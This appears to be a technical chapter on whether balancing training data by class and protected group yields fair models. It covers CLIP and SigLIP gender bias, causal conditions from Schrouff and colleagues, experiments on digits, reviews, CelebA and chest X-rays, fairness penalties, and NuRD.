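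The study separates representation bias, a general preference for one gender, from association bias, a link between gender and occupation. The researchers measured representation bias by whether a model assigned "man" or "woman" a higher average probability on 8,000 varied photographs. Balancing reduced both biases. Representation bias depended mainly on the last data used in training, even if these made up only 10% of the total, while association bias depended on how long the model trained on balanced data, whether early or late. A short round of balanced fine-tuning can therefore correct the general preference but leave much of the occupational stereotype.

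Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also tried to remove indirect links, such as between men and machines, by balancing gender against objects like computers and briefcases. This helped with representation bias but weakened the reduction in association bias, probably because the algorithm couldn't satisfy all the constraints at once.

They then trained SigLIP, a newer image-text model, on ten billion better-filtered examples and included these extra objects in the balancing. To measure association bias, they showed the model one man and one woman and asked which had a given occupation. The table gives the difference between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman for the most skewed occupation.

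| Test images | Unbalanced | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

A difference of 38.8 points means the model chose one gender about 69% of the time, and 29.9 means about 65%. Balancing removed between an eighth and just over a quarter of the bias. These tests don't compare predictions with people's real occupations, so they resemble demographic parity more than equal opportunity and can't show whether the model recognises male and female nurses equally well.

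More recent work adds to the evidence that such biases come from pretraining data. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports that studies of CLIP almost universally trace its social biases to stereotypes in its web data, and *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) links differences in bias between models to their training data. Balancing a list of occupations may still not remove these biases, since the SigLIP model kept most of its association bias.

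In the main CLIP experiments, balancing improved image classification on average but made the models worse at matching images with captions. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues traced this loss to the removal of pictures of people, who rarely appear in the classification tests but appear in more than 40% of the images in matching tests such as COCO. The loss disappeared with SigLIP and the filtered data. Accuracy on ImageNet without task-specific training rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and the share of COCO images with a correct caption among the model's top five rose from 86.0% to 87.1%.

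## Causal conditions under which balancing yields a fair model

Balancing removed most of the gap between groups in some of these experiments and very little in others. Schrouff and colleagues trace part of the difference to how the data arose. They derive conditions under which the predictions of a model trained on balanced data will not depend on the protected group, and they test cases where those conditions fail.

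### Causal graphs and the parts of the input

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The arrows determine which variables are independent of each other, and whether fixing the value of another variable changes that.

In a chest X-ray, for example, pneumonia (the class) causes shadows on the lungs, and the patient's sex (the protected group) affects the shape of the chest. Even if neither sex nor pneumonia causes the other, a hidden factor, such as which hospital supplied the image, can make them correlated. One hospital might treat mostly women and also see sicker patients.

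Schrouff and colleagues split the input into three parts. Class features, such as the lung shadows, are causally connected to the class but not to the group. Group features, such as chest shape, are causally connected to the group but not to the class. Mixed features are causally connected to both, like the colour of a bear's fur in a wildlife photograph, which depends on the species and the habitat. A developer wants a model that relies only on the class features, but usually has just the whole image or text and can't separate these parts.

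### Which conclusions carry over to CB and JB

The balanced distribution in this theory comes from reweighing, which keeps the original class and group shares. Most of the conclusions don't depend on those shares, so they also hold for conditional balance and joint balance.

The theory considers every distribution that has the original class shares and the original features within each cell, with any correlation between class and group. A model is risk-invariant if its average loss is the same on all of them. Proposition 4.2 gives two conditions on the balanced data:

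- Within each class, the class features are independent of the group.
- The class features contain everything that the input reveals about the class.

If both hold, the model with the lowest loss on the balanced data is risk-invariant and optimal. Schrouff and colleagues use "optimal" to mean optimal on every distribution in the family, but their proof shows this only relative to other risk-invariant models. A model that uses the correlation can do better on distributions where the correlation persists.

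Corollary 4.3 states conditions that a developer could check on the original data. The first is unchanged. In place of the second, the group and mixed features must be independent of the class and the class features within each group. Let k stand for the class features and r for all the others. For any balanced distribution with class shares Q(y) and group shares Q(z), the ideal score is

Q(y|k,r) = Q(y) · P(k|y) · Σ_z Q(z)P(r|z) / Σ_y′ [Q(y′) · P(k|y′) · Σ_z Q(z)P(r|z)]

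The sum over groups is the same above and below the line, so it cancels:

Q(y|k,r) = Q(y) · P(k|y) / Σ_y′ Q(y′) · P(k|y′)

Because neither r nor the group shares remain, reweighing and conditional balance lead to the same ideal model, whether or not that model takes the group as an input. Joint balance also leads to a model that does not depend on r, but its scores are based on equally frequent classes.

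| If the conditions hold, the ideal model | Reweighing | CB | JB |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses only the class features | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| is risk-invariant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| has the lowest loss of any risk-invariant model at the original class shares | Yes | Yes | Only if the classes are equal in size |
| satisfies equalised odds on the original data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| satisfies demographic parity on the balanced data | Yes | Yes | Yes |

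The last two rows correspond to Propositions B.5 and B.1. By Proposition B.5, if the class features are independent of the group within each class, balancing preserves that independence. A model that uses only those features then satisfies equalised odds both on the balanced data and at deployment.

Proposition B.1 concerns demographic parity. Under the same condition, the distribution of class features in group z of the balanced data is Σ_y P(k|y)Q(y), which is the same for every group. That parity disappears at deployment if the real base rates differ.

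The earlier Gaussian example fails the first condition. Its single feature separated the classes better in group A than in group B, so the feature depended on the group even within a class. Both CB and JB left a TPR gap.

### When the features cause the class

The first condition usually holds when the class causes the features. In the X-ray graph, the hidden factor can connect sex to the lung shadows only through the disease. Among patients with pneumonia, the shadows therefore look the same in both sexes.

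Balancing often fails when the features cause the class. Suppose that a bank has 400 borrowers, 100 for each combination of income and ethnic group, and that local unemployment, which the bank doesn't record, makes repayment less common in group B.

| | A, repaid | A, defaulted | B, repaid | B, defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 90 | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| Low income | 60 | 40 | 20 | 80 |

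Half of each group has a high income, so income is independent of ethnicity in the population. But among those who repaid, 60% of group A and 75% of group B have a high income, because low earners in group B rarely repaid. If the bank approved exactly the people with high incomes, it would satisfy demographic parity but have a TPR of 60% in group A and 75% in group B. It would therefore violate equal opportunity, and no choice of cell weights would change those two rates.

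Balancing also creates a link between income and ethnicity that the original data lack. It gives more weight to group B's repayers, who mostly have high incomes, and to group A's defaulters, who mostly have low ones. Under CB, 43% of group A and 57% of group B have a high income. Under JB, the shares are 40% and 54%.

Schrouff and colleagues' Proposition 5.1 covers this effect. Balancing makes class and group independent, but the balanced data can still differ from data generated without the hidden factor. Credit and income datasets are probably closer to this case than to the X-ray case, since savings and education affect who repays and who earns more.

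### Four tests with known causes

Schrouff and colleagues built four tasks in which they controlled the causes. The first four rows of results below come from these set-ups:

- **Digits.** A network decides whether a handwritten digit is below five. Red or blue noise at the top of the image marks the group. In the unbalanced data, 95% of the small digits and 10% of the large ones have red noise.
- **Reviews.** BERT predicts from the text of an Amazon review whether readers found it helpful, so the features cause the class. Common words such as "the" get one of two meaningless endings, which mark the group.

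The other two tasks modify the digits. One adds a green cross whose position, left or right, also correlates with the class, and balances only class and noise colour. The other makes the noise colour a mixed feature, with blue noise if the digit is large or the group is 1.

In the final test data, the class is independent of the group and of the cross. The equalised-odds gap is the average of the TPR gap and the FPR gap, in percentage points.

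| Task | Training data | Accuracy, training distribution | Accuracy, test | Worst-cell accuracy, test | Equalised-odds gap, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Unbalanced | 94% | 72% | 38% | 54 |
| Digits | Balanced | 87% | 88% | 84% | 2 |
| Reviews | Classes balanced | 66% | 56% | 9% | 54 |
| Reviews | Class and group balanced | 57% | 58% | 40% | 6 |
| Digits with cross | Balanced | 77% | 65% | 56% | 9 |
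| Digits with mixed colour | Balanced | 90% | 67% | 0% | 55 |

The paper's formula defines the worst group by protected group alone, but the figures only make sense for cells. With two groups of equal size and an overall accuracy of 72%, an accuracy of 38% in one group would require an impossible 106% in the other.

Balancing worked almost perfectly on the plain digits. A linear classifier could identify the noise colour almost every time from the last hidden layer of the network trained on unbalanced data, but did no better than chance with the network trained on balanced data. Classes and groups were already about equal in size, so this result applies to reweighing, CB and JB.

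On the reviews, balancing made the model much fairer. When tested on the same data, the fully balanced model was also slightly more accurate than the class-balanced one. Schrouff and colleagues say that balancing greatly reduced accuracy, because the class-balanced model reached 66% and the fully balanced one 57%, but these figures come from different distributions, and the class-balanced model could use the word endings to reach 66%. The experiments with a fairness penalty, described below, are better evidence that balancing wastes information.

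The green cross caused a smaller failure. Balancing class and colour left the cross correlated with the class and weakly correlated with the group, so a network that relied on it treated the groups differently. The same mechanism could explain why image classifiers still revealed gender after Wang and colleagues balanced their labels. The remaining equalised-odds gap of 9 points is far below the 54 points of the unbalanced digit model, although that model's images had no cross.

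The mixed colour was much more harmful. Schrouff and colleagues explain why using an example with a single feature, which equals 1 if the class or the group is 1. On balanced data, the ideal score is 2/3 when the feature is 1 and 0 otherwise. The average score is then 2/3 in group 1 and 1/3 in group 0, although both groups have the same base rate.

The worst-cell accuracy of zero also reflects a severe test. In the training data, every image with red noise showed a small digit, while in the test data the colour depended on the group alone. The test therefore changed the features within a cell as well as the cell shares. A network that had learned to call every red image small would get all the large red digits wrong. On data that followed the training rule, large digits would have blue noise in both groups, and the groups would have equal TPRs for that class.

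### Residual bias in CelebA

Nobody knows the causal graph for real photographs. Schrouff and colleagues trained a VGG network, an older image classifier, to detect blond hair in CelebA, and tested every version of it on balanced data.

| Training | Accuracy | Worst-cell accuracy | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 79% | 31% | 24 |
| Balanced data | 84% | 67% | 13 |
| Balanced data, pretrained network | 87% | 73% | 11 |
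| Original data with equalised-odds penalty | 81% | 15% | 0.1 |

Balancing halved the equalised-odds gap and doubled worst-cell accuracy, but a substantial gap remained. Four vision transformers with 17 to 690 million parameters, even the largest, also retained information about gender after balanced training.

The four cells of the balanced test set can't have been the same size. If they had been, an accuracy of 15% in one cell would have limited overall accuracy to 79%, but the penalised model reached 81%. The set seems to have kept more people without blond hair than with it, as reweighing and CB do, so these results are weaker evidence about JB.

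Schrouff and colleagues used the last two rows to look for the cause. Pretraining improved accuracy but barely reduced the equalised-odds gap, which suggested that poor features weren't the main problem. If mixed features were the cause, they expected a penalty to steer the network towards the class features. Instead, worst-cell accuracy fell, and they concluded that the cause was probably another hidden factor.

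This diagnosis is tentative. After balancing, CelebA's other labels showed no major pattern of correlation with hair colour, although many small correlations could add up. A strong penalty can also lower worst-cell accuracy by making the network predict blond hair less often for everyone. The penalised model's near-zero gap is compatible with the model missing most blond people of both genders.

### How balancing interacts with a fairness penalty

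A fairness penalty is a term added to the training loss. It grows as the model's scores depend more on the group. Schrouff and colleagues based theirs on maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. A demographic-parity penalty compares the groups' scores overall, while an equalised-odds penalty compares them within each class.

In the loan table, a demographic-parity penalty on the original data doesn't limit the model's use of income, because income is independent of ethnicity. On CB data, high incomes are more common in group B, so the same penalty reduces the model's reliance on income.

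The Amazon reviews showed this interference. On the original data, a medium or strong penalty kept the model's accuracy nearly constant across test sets with different correlations. On balanced data, a medium penalty made accuracy less stable, and accuracy was lower than on the original data at similar penalty strengths. Schrouff and colleagues therefore recommend the penalty without balancing for tasks like this one.

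When the class causes the features, an equalised-odds penalty doesn't conflict with balancing, because the class features are independent of the group within each class both before and after balancing. The penalty made little difference on the plain digits, where balancing had already worked. With the mixed colour, a medium penalty markedly improved worst-cell accuracy. With the green cross, worst-cell accuracy fell to chance, probably because the penalty left the network relying on the cross alone.

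Makar, Packer and colleagues studied the case where the class causes the features in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021), and made the opposite recommendation about demographic-parity penalties. In their graph, the class affects the input only through class features that a model can fully recover from the input. Their Proposition 1, on which Schrouff and colleagues build, shows that under this assumption the best model on reweighed data uses only those features.

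In this graph, the class features depend on the class, and base rates differ between groups, so these features are independent of the group only after balancing. A demographic-parity penalty therefore removes useful information when applied to the original data but not when applied to the balanced data, where it also reduces the variance that the weights add. The penalty should be applied to whichever distribution makes the legitimate features independent of the group, and the direction of causation determines which distribution that is.

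Makar and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, with sex as the protected group. They removed women without pneumonia until 90% of the women and 10% of the men had the disease. The table gives the average AUC over five runs.

| Training | Test data with sex and disease independent | Test data with the training correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No weights or fairness penalty | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Reweighing | 0.69 | 0.86 |
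| Demographic-parity penalty, no weights | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Equalised-odds penalty, no weights | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Reweighing and demographic-parity penalty | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The combination did best when sex no longer predicted the disease. The benefit of reweighing alone is less certain, because the untreated model's results varied widely between runs and it scored only 0.71 on data like its training data, where it should have had an advantage.

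Makar and colleagues didn't test CB or JB, but the cell shares show how noisy each would be. Women without pneumonia make up 2.5% of the training data, and each of their images gets a weight of 7 under reweighing, 10 under JB and 14 under CB. The effective sample size is 43% of the original number of images under reweighing, 27% under JB and 18% under CB. The ideal model is the same under reweighing and CB, but CB would need more data to approach it.

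### Independence that fails once the input is known

In *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain why mixed features make balancing fail. Class and group can be independent in the balanced data but dependent among people with the same input.

Suppose class and group are each 0 or 1 and the model's only input is their sum. When the sum is 1, either the class is 1 and the group is 0, or the reverse. Knowing the group would then reveal the class, but the model's input doesn't include the group, so its best prediction depends on the shares of the two groups.

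If the classes are equal in size and three quarters of people belong to group 0, the ideal score at a sum of 1 is 0.75 under reweighing, so the model predicts positive. The TPR is then 100% in both groups, but the FPR is zero in group 0 and 100% in group 1. If three quarters belong to group 1 instead, the score is 0.25 and the model predicts negative, so the TPR is zero in group 0 and 100% in group 1. With mixed features, the group shares can therefore determine whether equal opportunity holds under reweighing. CB and JB give a score of 0.5 in both cases.

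Puli and colleagues avoid this problem by looking for a representation of the input such that class and group stay independent among people who share it. In one of their examples, one feature is the class value minus the group value plus noise, and another is the class value plus the group value plus noise. Adding the two features cancels the group. Their Lemma 2 proves that the group shares don't matter for any such representation, so reweighing and CB lead to the same model. The class shares still matter, so if they differ between training and deployment, Puli and colleagues first reweight the classes to match deployment. JB would match only a deployment with equal class shares.

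Their method, NuRD, combines reweighing with a penalty on any dependence between the group and the pair formed by class and representation. They prove that the ideal result predicts at least as well as using the class shares alone, no matter how the correlation changes. Balancing without a suitable representation has no such guarantee.

In a version of Waterbirds, 90% of the training birds appeared on their usual background and 90% of the test birds on the other. NuRD reached 83% accuracy on the test set, compared with 66% for ordinary training and 90% for a model trained on data without the correlation. Another test used chest X-rays from two sources, with the correlation between source and pneumonia reversed in the test data. NuRD reached 61% and ordinary training 37%, and Puli and colleagues consider both results too low for clinical use. These comparisons don't show how much of the gain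 came from the weights and how much from the penalty.

### Hidden factors in recent work

*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* describes a chest X-ray model that performed better for one sex. Balancing the sexes didn't help. Later research found that chest drains and ECG wires appeared in different proportions of men's and women's images, and that the model used these objects as signs of disease. Balancing the test data for the objects made performance equal across the sexes.

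The study reproduced this pattern in four image and text datasets. In its X-ray dataset, pacemaker status matched disease status in 95% of the images for one sex and 80% for the other. The sexes were equal in number and half of each had the disease, so conditional balance and joint balance weights calculated from sex and disease would all equal one and leave the data unchanged.

Balancing disease and pacemaker instead removes their overall correlation, but the study's cell shares imply that the two would still match (both present or both absent) in 73% of the weighted images for one sex and 36% for the other. Only balancing all eight combinations of sex, disease and pacemaker removes the link within each sex. Across 306 trained models, some choices of groups performed worse than no mitigation. The study proposes that a grouping works better the closer its weights can bring the training data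 to the unbiased test distribution.

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) applies Makar and colleagues' graph to biographies, with occupation as the class and gender as the group. It assumes that occupation determines the job-related content and that gender appears in names and pronouns. The method uses a language model at test time to change the names and pronouns while keeping the rest of the text, instead of relying on balanced training data.

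If that graph were right for Bios, an ideal model trained on CB or JB data would recognise men and women equally well in every occupation, but the better-tuned CB models still had gaps of about seven to ten points. Small test cells and imperfect training account for some of these gaps, but men and women in the same occupation may also describe different work. A biography's job-related content would then be a mixed feature, and changing the names and pronouns would not remove that difference.
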